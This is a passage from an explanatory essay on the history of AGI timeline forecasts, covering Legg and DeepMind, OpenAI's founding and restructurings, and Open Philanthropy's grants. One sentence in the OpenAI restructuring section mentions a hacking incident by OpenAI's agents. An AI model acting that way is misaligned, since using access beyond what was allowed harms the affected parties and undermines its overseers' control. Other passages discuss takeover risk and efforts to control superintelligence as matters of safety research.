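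Legg connected hardware to algorithms differently. In the 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel asked him how he had arrived at his forecast so early. Legg credited Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which convinced him in about 2001 that computing power and the amount of data in the world would grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms that improve with more of both would become increasingly valuable, so more people would look for them. Finding them would make data and computers more valuable, which would increase investment in both. He calculated that in the 2020s developers would be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and guessed that this would eventually lead to AGI.

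This is a stronger argument than Bostrom's because it does not need neuroscientists to finish their work on time. It also describes what happened fairly well, since developers did find methods that improve with scale, and they do train models on far more text than anyone could read. The last step was a guess. Nothing in the trends shows that a lifetime's worth of data is the amount that matters, and a child learns to speak from much less text than a language model uses. (Open Philanthropy later based a much more detailed forecast on the same comparison between computers and brains.)

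### Legg's forecast

Legg wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, on a mathematical theory of intelligence that he had worked on with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In Hutter's theory, an ideal agent combines a perfect predictor of sequences with a search through possible actions and a reward signal. No computer can run the perfect predictor, but the theory suggests that anyone with a very good one has already solved much of the problem. Legg told Patel that large language models, which learn by predicting text, fit this picture.

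Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, reviewed his predictions at the end of the decade. He no longer thought computing power would hold AGI back. A personal computer with two good graphics cards could already perform about 10¹³ operations a second, a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, and neuroscience encouraged him. The brain appeared to learn from reward in much the same way as a known family of computer programs, which suggested that such programs could be part of a working design. He expected the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to be much harder to understand. But he guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would have something that could do its job, whether or not anyone understood the cortex itself.

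Legg's most likely year was still 2025. When he tried to put numbers on his beliefs, he got an average of 2028 and a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that other well-informed people would give quite different dates, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be so confident. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher with expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He added that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, which he did not expect to help much. The few people Legg knew who followed the same fields as he did gave similar dates, but he admitted they were probably a biased sample.

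At the end of 2011 Legg restated the forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war happened. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The waiting time itself has a long tail, so the small chance of a very late date pulls the mean above the mode.

His mode and mean determine the rest of the distribution. If the bell curve has centre μ and standard deviation σ, the mode is e^(μ − σ²), the median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). Counting from the end of 2011, the mode is 13 years away and the mean is 16. Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 16/13, so σ is about 0.37 and the median is about 15 years. His forecast therefore gives a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by around the start of 2027.

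Legg also gave three separate years in an interview in 2011, again assuming no catastrophe.

| Legg's forecasts in 2011 | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the log-normal distribution | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |
| Years he gave in the interview | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |

The medians nearly agree, but the interview answers are much less certain. They also roughly fit a log-normal distribution with a mode of about 2022 and a mean of about 2032. Legg may not have worked out what his formula implied for the later years. In 2011, the two forecasts would have differed by 14 years on how long society should be prepared to wait.

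When he restated the forecast, he also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind came close in 2022, a little after his deadline, with Gato, a single model that handled images, text, video games and the control of a robot.

### Why they founded a company

On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a talk in London to about 50 people. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that Legg ended with a scenario for the early 2020s in which many groups are working on AI designs modelled on the brain, and those with promising results get access to the biggest supercomputers. An almost human-level program then runs on a machine far more powerful than the one it was designed for, and superintelligence may appear suddenly, when nobody has a practical theory of how to make such a machine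 safe.

Legg considered AI the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. Asked for the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said nobody had a good estimate. He did not think researchers could solve the problem in advance. They did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so he expected purely abstract work on its safety to be shaky. Andrew Ng's objection was similar, but Legg drew the opposite conclusion, that if people can make AI safe only once they know how it works, people who care about safety should help build it.

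That put him at odds with the Singularity Institute, even though he had won a $10,000 prize in its name. In a 2009 blog post, quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he described the institute's approach as "betting on one horse". He thought a single, centrally coordinated project that had to prove its design correct would almost certainly fail. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress.

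A university group was a real alternative, since Legg was working at University College London, where Hassabis had trained in neuroscience. But human-level AI had a bad reputation among academics. In 2009 Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the subject out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks. In *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*, he recalled that around 2010 other researchers, some of whom later applied for jobs at DeepMind, would roll their eyes and walk away when he brought up AGI.

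Another reason, Legg told Patel, was that DeepMind could take on bigger projects, with bigger teams, than many academic groups could. The founders raised some of the money for this from Peter Thiel, who had also supported the Singularity Institute, though he compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia. Hassabis also had a patriotic wish to show that someone could build a company like this in Britain, according to a review in the newsletter AI Book Review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him.

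Concern about risk led to little safety research at first. Legg says that DeepMind hired its first safety researcher in about 2013, and that the researcher agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared that giving up his other work would hurt his career. Legg believes the company gave the subject credibility by publishing on it and discussing it openly. When Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for the abilities of AI, Legg said it was hard to judge. He thought DeepMind had probably sped up AI somewhat, but that others would have made many of the same advances soon anyway.

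If he is right, the founders gained a place at the front of the field while speeding up AI only slightly. But fear of Google's lead after it bought DeepMind helped persuade other people to found OpenAI, and it is hard to call that a small effect on the pace of AI.

### The ethics board and the search for independence

When the founders sold the company, they tried to protect their aims by keeping a degree of independence and their London headquarters. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) describes safety as a formal condition of the sale. Suleyman pushed hardest for a board to oversee ethics and safety, according to LessWrong's *Book review* of the same biography.

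Google set up an ethics board after the purchase, but neither company would name its members. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether it was competent or independent, and its members could not easily put public pressure on Google. DeepMind later opened an ethics research unit that worked in public, with Bostrom as an adviser. But researchers who study the effects of AI on society have no power to stop a product.

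The founders also failed to win more independence. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." A structure that let DeepMind hold back its best work would have been most useful at this point, when Google had the strongest commercial reason to oppose it.

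Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, because competition, including with China, made it hard for anyone to slow down alone. Legg had warned in 2011 that by the time mainstream researchers took the risk seriously, companies and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) linked the reorganisation to delayed models and a string of departures. According to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), Hassabis instead said that he wanted to concentrate on the broader development of AGI, which he described as "close at hand".

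### What they expect now

Legg still gives 2028 as his date, but he now separates two levels of AGI. In the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (December 2025), he defined "minimal AGI" as a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He would test a system on thousands of tasks for which he knew typical human performance. If it passed them all, a team would spend a month or two looking for an ordinary mental task it could not do, and it would qualify only if they found none. "Full AGI" would also match the most exceptional human achievements, such as new theories in physics. He put minimal AGI at 50% likely by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

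Legg presents a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 as the forecast he has held since 2009, but keeping the same date has made the forecast more optimistic. His 2011 distribution gave about a 43% chance of arrival by the end of 2025. He thinks AGI had not arrived by then, because AI systems were still poor at learning new skills over time and at reasoning about what they see. With those years ruled out, the same distribution gives only a little over a one-in-three chance by the end of 2028 and doesn't reach 50% until about 2030. To stay at 50% by 2028, he must either have been encouraged by recent progress or be using an easier definition of AGI than he was in 2011.

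In 2009 Legg joked that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny it. If Chen and his co-authors are right that it existed by February 2026, Legg may have been one of those sceptics, since their definition is very close to his minimal AGI.

He also expects machines to far surpass people, again because of hardware. The brain weighs a few pounds and uses about 20 watts, while a data centre can weigh millions of pounds and use 200 megawatts. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second and send signals at about 30 metres a second, while a data centre's components switch billions of times a second and its signals travel at up to the speed of light. The data centre's advantage is a million times or more on each measure, which makes it hard to believe that human intelligence is a physical limit. But this comparison can't be used to predict when the algorithms will arrive, and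 neither can the fact that supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in 2005.

Hassabis has moved his date for AGI earlier. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reported that in June 2025 he spoke of AGI helping people to colonise the galaxy from 2030. By October 2026 he expected AGI within two or three years, which *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) gives as 2028 or perhaps 2029. He defines AGI as human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, and *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. A machine that could match Einstein would be closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. If that is Hassabis's standard, he expects it several years sooner than Legg, who gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and, if it arrives then, expects full AGI in 2031 at the earliest.

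## OpenAI, 2015, and the argument from uncertainty

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of AI researchers launched OpenAI as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Yudkowsky and Legg had each started from a predicted date for human-level AI. OpenAI's founders said publicly that AI was too hard to predict to set such a date, and they treated the uncertainty as a reason to start an institute.

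### Surprises in both directions

In its launch announcement, OpenAI recalled that early researchers had expected tasks such as chess to lead them to human-level methods. The solutions turned out to be narrow. A chess program searched through a huge number of moves, which is little help with most other problems. Deep learning, in which a network learns its own method from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote, then surprised people by working on many kinds of problem. Researchers had explored it for decades before it began to give the best results in recognising images, translating text and understanding speech. The founders wrote that this history made it hard to say when human-level AI might come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need "a leading research institution" that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

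On its own, the disappointment over chess is a reason to expect AI later. Together, the two surprises suggest that forecasters should spread their probability over many years, including early ones.

Suppose a leading institution takes ten years to build. One founded now would be ready in year 10, and one founded ten years from now would be ready in year 20, so starting now makes a difference only if AI arrives in between. If the chance of that is 5%, and an institution that is ready has a 1% chance of turning a bad outcome into a good one, then starting now has a one in 2,000 chance of changing the outcome. Even if starting early cost an extra $1 billion, it would be worth the money as long as the good outcome was worth over $2 trillion more than the bad one. That is less than 3% of world output in 2015.

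The argument's weak point is its assumption of a one-in-a-hundred chance of helping, because AI's history of surprises gives no information about that chance. If a new institute instead hurries its competitors and makes a bad outcome one percentage point more likely, the same calculation is a reason not to found it.

Altman had made a similar argument on his blog earlier that year. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no strong opinion on whether it was ten or a hundred years away, since researchers might be completely off track or "one algorithm away". He criticized the "sloppy, dangerous thinking" of the many people who agreed that such a machine would be very dangerous but were sure it was far off or would never come.

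In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he leaned towards a later date, writing that the machine was "probably still decades away". He suggested that readers who wanted to guess start with the brain's 100 trillion connections and assume that a neuron fires about five times a second. If each signal counts as one operation, the total is 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, five times Moravec's estimate. The fastest supercomputers had already passed that total, so by this reckoning the date depended mostly on algorithms.

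In the posts, Altman called for governments to regulate AI, through a new agency in the United States, and to require safeguards such as human approval for each round of a program's self-improvement. He did not propose a new laboratory, but he wrote that a great deal would depend on the first superhuman machine, which gave him a reason to care who built it.

### Someone other than Google

The founders' emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, contain a motive missing from the announcement. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk on 25 May 2015 that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project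 for AI". A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals. A board of five would decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious, and he hoped its members would include himself, Musk and Bill Gates.

These plans were more demanding than the public ones because they required being first, whereas a leading institution can do its job while another is slightly ahead. An institution that has to be first must outspend Google or have better ideas, and can't easily slow down.

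In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of success was growing every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. The argument from uncertainty works with a much lower probability. He said the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", without giving evidence in the email. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, was less alarmed. He replied that the field still lacked key ideas, including how to transfer what a system learns from one task to another, and that it was doing "pretty badly with language". DeepMind did not build human-level AI in the next three years, which fits Sutskever's view better but does not refute a forecast of little more than 10%.

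### A non-profit, open research and a billion dollars

The founders said they chose a non-profit so that they could build value for everyone instead of for shareholders. Three weeks before the launch, Musk had written that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better.

The charitable mission helped with hiring. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. The next day OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Some could still earn far more elsewhere, and one had a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year. Altman reported that the staff were in good spirits and thought DeepMind could not offer them the chance to "do the right thing".

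OpenAI meant open publication to prevent a concentration of power. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, argued in a draft explanation for *Wired* that many AI agents with about the same abilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) objected that this works if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, but that if progress is sudden and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps whoever has the most hardware and the fewest scruples.

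Someone sent Musk the essay three weeks after the launch, and Sutskever largely accepted the objection. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. To him, "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

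OpenAI gave the public a fairly similar account, so this was less of a secret plan to abandon openness than it looks. On an early mission page, written when it had 60 staff, OpenAI said it expected to keep some technologies private in the long term for safety reasons. Even the launch announcement may have had a qualification. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted for the Future of Life Institute on launch day, includes a copy in which AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". OpenAI did not tell the public how much openness mattered as a way to attract staff.

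Musk proposed the $1 billion figure. Altman and Brockman had planned to announce $100 million, but Musk told Brockman that this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. According to OpenAI figures reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Musk donated under $45 million and other donors, including Open Philanthropy, gave over $90 million. Together, these donations came to roughly a seventh of the pledge.

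### How the need for compute ended the non-profit plan

In early 2016 Sutskever thought that ideas mattered more than large computer clusters. By June 2017 he had almost reversed his view and told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A large cluster had previously let a laboratory run more experiments at once but not finish each one sooner, so a university could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times as large. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota already used more than 1,000 processor cores per experiment, even for the simpler one-against-one version.

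A month later Sutskever wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use so much compute that researchers might wake up to AGI, provided they had the right algorithm. He expected finding that algorithm to take another two to four years, which puts AGI between 2023 and 2025. He thought the hardware would cost less than $10 billion, a limit about 75 times what the non-profit is known to have raised.

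Nineteen months after OpenAI announced that nobody could predict human-level AI, its chief scientist had a fairly precise forecast and was using it to argue for more money. Robotics was far from solved by 2020, and ChatGPT, the first chatbot to convince a mass audience, came in late 2022. If Chen and his co-authors are right that AGI is already here, Sutskever's date was only slightly too early, but by the panel's stricter definition it was probably wrong by many years. He was right that who could compete would depend on compute.

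According to OpenAI (2024), in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Musk and the others agreed in the summer of 2017 that a for-profit company was the next step, but they could not agree on who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control and to be chief executive, and he had a company registered for the purpose that September. Brockman and Sutskever replied that Musk feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They also admitted that the prospect of making money had been driving their own decisions. Musk broke off the talks, later suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left in February 2018. At the end of that year he told his former colleagues that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

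OpenAI (2019) announced a compromise, a company called OpenAI LP that could take investors' money but would answer to the non-profit's board. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the non-profit. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman defended the change in Fortune (2019), predicting that OpenAI would need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised.

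Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could refuse to license any technology if licensing it would conflict with the mission. When OpenAI set up the company, it had said it would work only on new technologies, not commercial products, and hoped to leave the question of how to make a return until after it had created safe AGI. In 2020 it began selling access to its language models.

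### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and called the timeline uncertain. It also addressed the danger of a race by promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

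Few companies have promised anything like this, but OpenAI left itself a lot of discretion. It would have to estimate a rival's chances, decide whether the rival's values were good enough, and negotiate the terms. It would do this when it was probably close to AGI itself and had investors waiting for a return. The founders had also started OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind, the most likely rival, and the promise would not have applied to DeepMind if Musk's opinion of it was the standard.

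By late 2026 the Charter's trigger does not look remote. Hassabis expects AGI within two or three years, and Legg gives even odds of his "minimal AGI" by 2028. Neither forecast includes DeepMind's own chance of reaching AGI first, which the trigger depends on.

In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list that does not contain the promise. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. OpenAI would have given up the race alone under the old promise, but it now expects to slow down only in cooperation with others.

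Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported in September that the three companies, which remain competitors, had been working together on safety for several weeks.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. This time OpenAI gave a timeline. It believed that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and it set a goal of solving the main technical problems in four years. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind. They planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of compute to run it on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence.

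Four years from July 2023 would end in mid-2027, before the end of the decade, so OpenAI had at least compared the time it needed with the time available. But it had little basis for thinking that four years would be enough. In January 2018 Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years, or by early 2021. The expected date had since moved to mid-2027.

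The compute promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute grew tenfold by the end of the four years, the team's share would fall to 2%.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get compute. The remaining members joined other research groups at OpenAI. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and Leike went to Anthropic, which other former OpenAI staff had started in 2021.

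OpenAI continued alignment research after dissolving the team. But the team's separate status, deadline and fixed share of compute had given outsiders a way to check whether the company was keeping its word. The team had no more power than DeepMind's ethics board to make its parent company keep a promise.

### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In November 2023 the non-profit's directors used their control over the company to fire Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. The board had the legal power that the 2019 structure gave it, but in practice could not use it against the staff on whom the company depended.

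OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, turning its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a social purpose as well as shareholders. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* reported that investors could now earn unlimited returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still oversaw the company and held 26% of it, while Microsoft held 27%.

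The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent months negotiating the terms. Those that California obtained require OpenAI to use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, give priority to safety and stay in California, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

Critics think the Foundation's control over the company is mainly formal. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. These nine must protect the mission as Foundation directors and look after investors as company directors. The agreement required OpenAI to add one director who served only the Foundation. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it chose Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. The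 review dismissed the appointment as public relations after that summer's hacking by OpenAI's agents, but an independent expert can ask useful questions whatever the reason for choosing him.

Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. He wanted Altman off the board, the for-profit structure undone and $150 billion paid to charity, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). At the trial in Oakland, Brockman revealed that his stake was worth about $30 billion. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not control it. Its lawyers also argued that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).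 Fear of DeepMind had also led to the creation of the non-profit.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding as her own, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore did not decide who was right. The cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to The American Bazaar. Musk said he would appeal.

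### Whether OpenAI needed the money

The emails largely support OpenAI's claim that it needed capital. By 2017 its researchers expected to need billions of dollars, donors had given a small fraction of that, and Musk thought even several hundred million would not be enough. A charity probably could not have kept up with Google on donations alone.

This justifies the 2019 company only if OpenAI had to keep up with Google. The Charter claimed it did, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". But the Charter also said OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. A smaller non-profit that studied safety and shared its results would also have served the mission, though with much less influence over the companies building the largest models.

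The need for capital is a weaker defence of the later changes. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the cap on returns as a safeguard because it removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. It also listed the Charter's promise to assist other projects as a safeguard. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025 and left the promise out of its 2026 principles. Unlimited returns surely make it easier to raise money, but by OpenAI's own reasoning they also bring back that incentive. Leaving out the promise is harder to justify by the need for capital, unless investors would have refused to fund a company that might one day step aside to help another project.

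By 2025 investors were also close to reaching the cap. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* notes that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion in 2019, its first investors would reach the limit at a valuation of $300 billion. By the time of the trial the valuation was $852 billion. If we ignore later share issues, an early stake of $10 million would have grown to $2.84 billion, of which $1.84 billion would have gone to the non-profit under the cap. The Foundation's 26% stake is still worth about $220 billion at that valuation. The charity may not have lost money overall, but the public no longer has a limit on what investors can gain from taking risks.

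OpenAI has been more faithful to its aim of spreading AI widely. Altman still warns against leaving superintelligence to a handful of companies, and ChatGPT has given a great many people access to capable AI. But Altman originally worried about who would control the first general AI, and OpenAI's customers do not decide what the company trains next or when it should stop.

It is therefore too strong to say that OpenAI abandoned its mission, but it did drop several commitments that would have required large sacrifices. However, in September 2026 it ruled out going public that year because of concerns about AI safety, even though this could let Anthropic go public first (Curry, 2026, *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*). The delay is a sacrifice, though a much smaller one than if OpenAI stopped its own work to help a rival.

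## Open Philanthropy, 2015, and forecasts based on computation

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a grant-maker that spends mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began studying AI timelines in 2015, and its forecasts have helped determine which institutes could hire and grow. Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* in 2022 that Open Philanthropy had $20 billion, probably most of the money in its field.

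### From "very little" to one chance in ten

Open Philanthropy's first review was Luke Muehlhauser's *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), which the first section drew on for definitions. Muehlhauser's answer to the title question was "Very little." He found only one survey of experts without serious flaws in how they were chosen. It covered the 100 most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2024 and 50% by 2050. But their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 110 years for the 50% date. Muehlhauser suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems to need a clear path and anything later sounds overconfident.

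He gave very little weight to the older argument from brains and hardware. Estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and every allowance he had seen for the difficulty of writing the software looked like a guess. But he confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years, and he was right by his definition of HLMI, which covered 95% of occupations.

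Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, wanted a probability he could use to make decisions. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), he forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI could meet this definition without matching people at everything, for example by doing the work of the scientists behind some other revolutionary technology, or by doing the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 at roughly the cost of human labor.

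Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He was only moderately sure of that figure, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would not bring it below 1%. He relied mostly on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other researchers listed kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list did not look especially long, and no item clearly needed decades of trial and error. The group's own estimates, taken together, pointed to a chance of at least 10%.

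Outsiders could not check this reasoning, because Karnofsky did not publish the list or the individual estimates. He acknowledged that the advisers were his friends and early in their careers. But he claimed much less than Yudkowsky or Legg had, and he said that a longer and more varied list would have changed his mind. For comparison, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

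### Turning the forecast into grants

Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, neglect by others, and tractability, meaning whether money could achieve anything. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky applied all three criteria to AI. He thought the stakes were high enough, compared with those of the funder's work on American policy, to more than outweigh a 90% chance that the problem would not arise within 20 years. He worried about people misusing powerful AI, and about accidents in which a system pursued a badly specified goal. As for neglect, he knew of no large private funder in the area apart from Elon Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI.

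His main doubt had been about tractability, because he had thought that methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that earlier technical work would be irrelevant. The forecast weakened this objection, because methods have less time to change in 20 years than in 100. Suppose that safety research done in 2016 has a 20% chance of being useful if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, but only a 2% chance if it arrives later. If the chance of early arrival is 10%, the early case adds 2 percentage points to the research's overall chance of being useful and the late case adds 1.8, so the early case accounts for more than half of the research's value even though it is unlikely.

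Karnofsky also thought philanthropy worked slowly, by supporting people and organisations until a field grew around them, which made 20 years an urgent deadline. If he had thought the chance of AI within that time was negligible, he would still have funded the cause, but with lower priority. He listed several ways he might be wrong, including that he and his advisers were in an "echo chamber". To test this, he asked for conversations with 35 AI researchers, especially sceptics, and got 25. He met less opposition than he expected, although a few prominent researchers who were likely to be sceptical declined to talk.

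The programme supported existing institutes as well as new researchers. It funded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and MIRI, which received $3.75 million over three years according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Later grants helped pay for MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, and for computing at Steinhardt's laboratory in Berkeley. In 2025 the think tank RAND received $2.5 million for work on new technologies.

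### The grant to OpenAI

The most controversial grant went to OpenAI, a laboratory that was trying to build human-level AI. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) announced $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed this wider partnership instead. It wrote that the case for the grant depended mainly on the chance to influence OpenAI.

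The forecast was central to the decision. Open Philanthropy expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the leading laboratories would have far more influence than organisations that only studied risk. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description. A seat on the board might also be useful in many futures, whereas a particular research project might be useful in only one.

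The funder disclosed that Amodei and another adviser, Paul Christiano, both worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers discount the funder's judgement but did not make it independent, because the same small group had supplied the forecast, advised on the grant and worked for the organisation that received it.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, which had $1 billion in pledges. He concluded that OpenAI must have wanted something else, which he thought was the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A commenter replied that OpenAI might not have received the pledged money yet. Hoffman answered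 that if the grant did matter financially, it was helping to expand an organisation that he believed was increasing the risk.

The commenter was right about the pledges. According to OpenAI's later figures, the non-profit received roughly $135 million in donations, so the grant was about a fifth of the total. The people Hoffman was arguing against, who thought the board seat was cheap, had estimated the grant at only 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment. A defender of the grant wrote in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* that OpenAI did not depend on it, and that Altman had been happy for the funder either to join or to stay out. OpenAI might well have found the money elsewhere, but the grant was more than a token contribution.

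It is harder to show what Karnofsky achieved as one director on OpenAI's board. The same defender says he encouraged its leaders to spend time on safety and governance. During the three years of the grant, OpenAI created its for-profit company and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky may have won safeguards that OpenAI would otherwise have left out of the new structure, such as the cap on returns, which OpenAI has since removed.

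### Biological anchors

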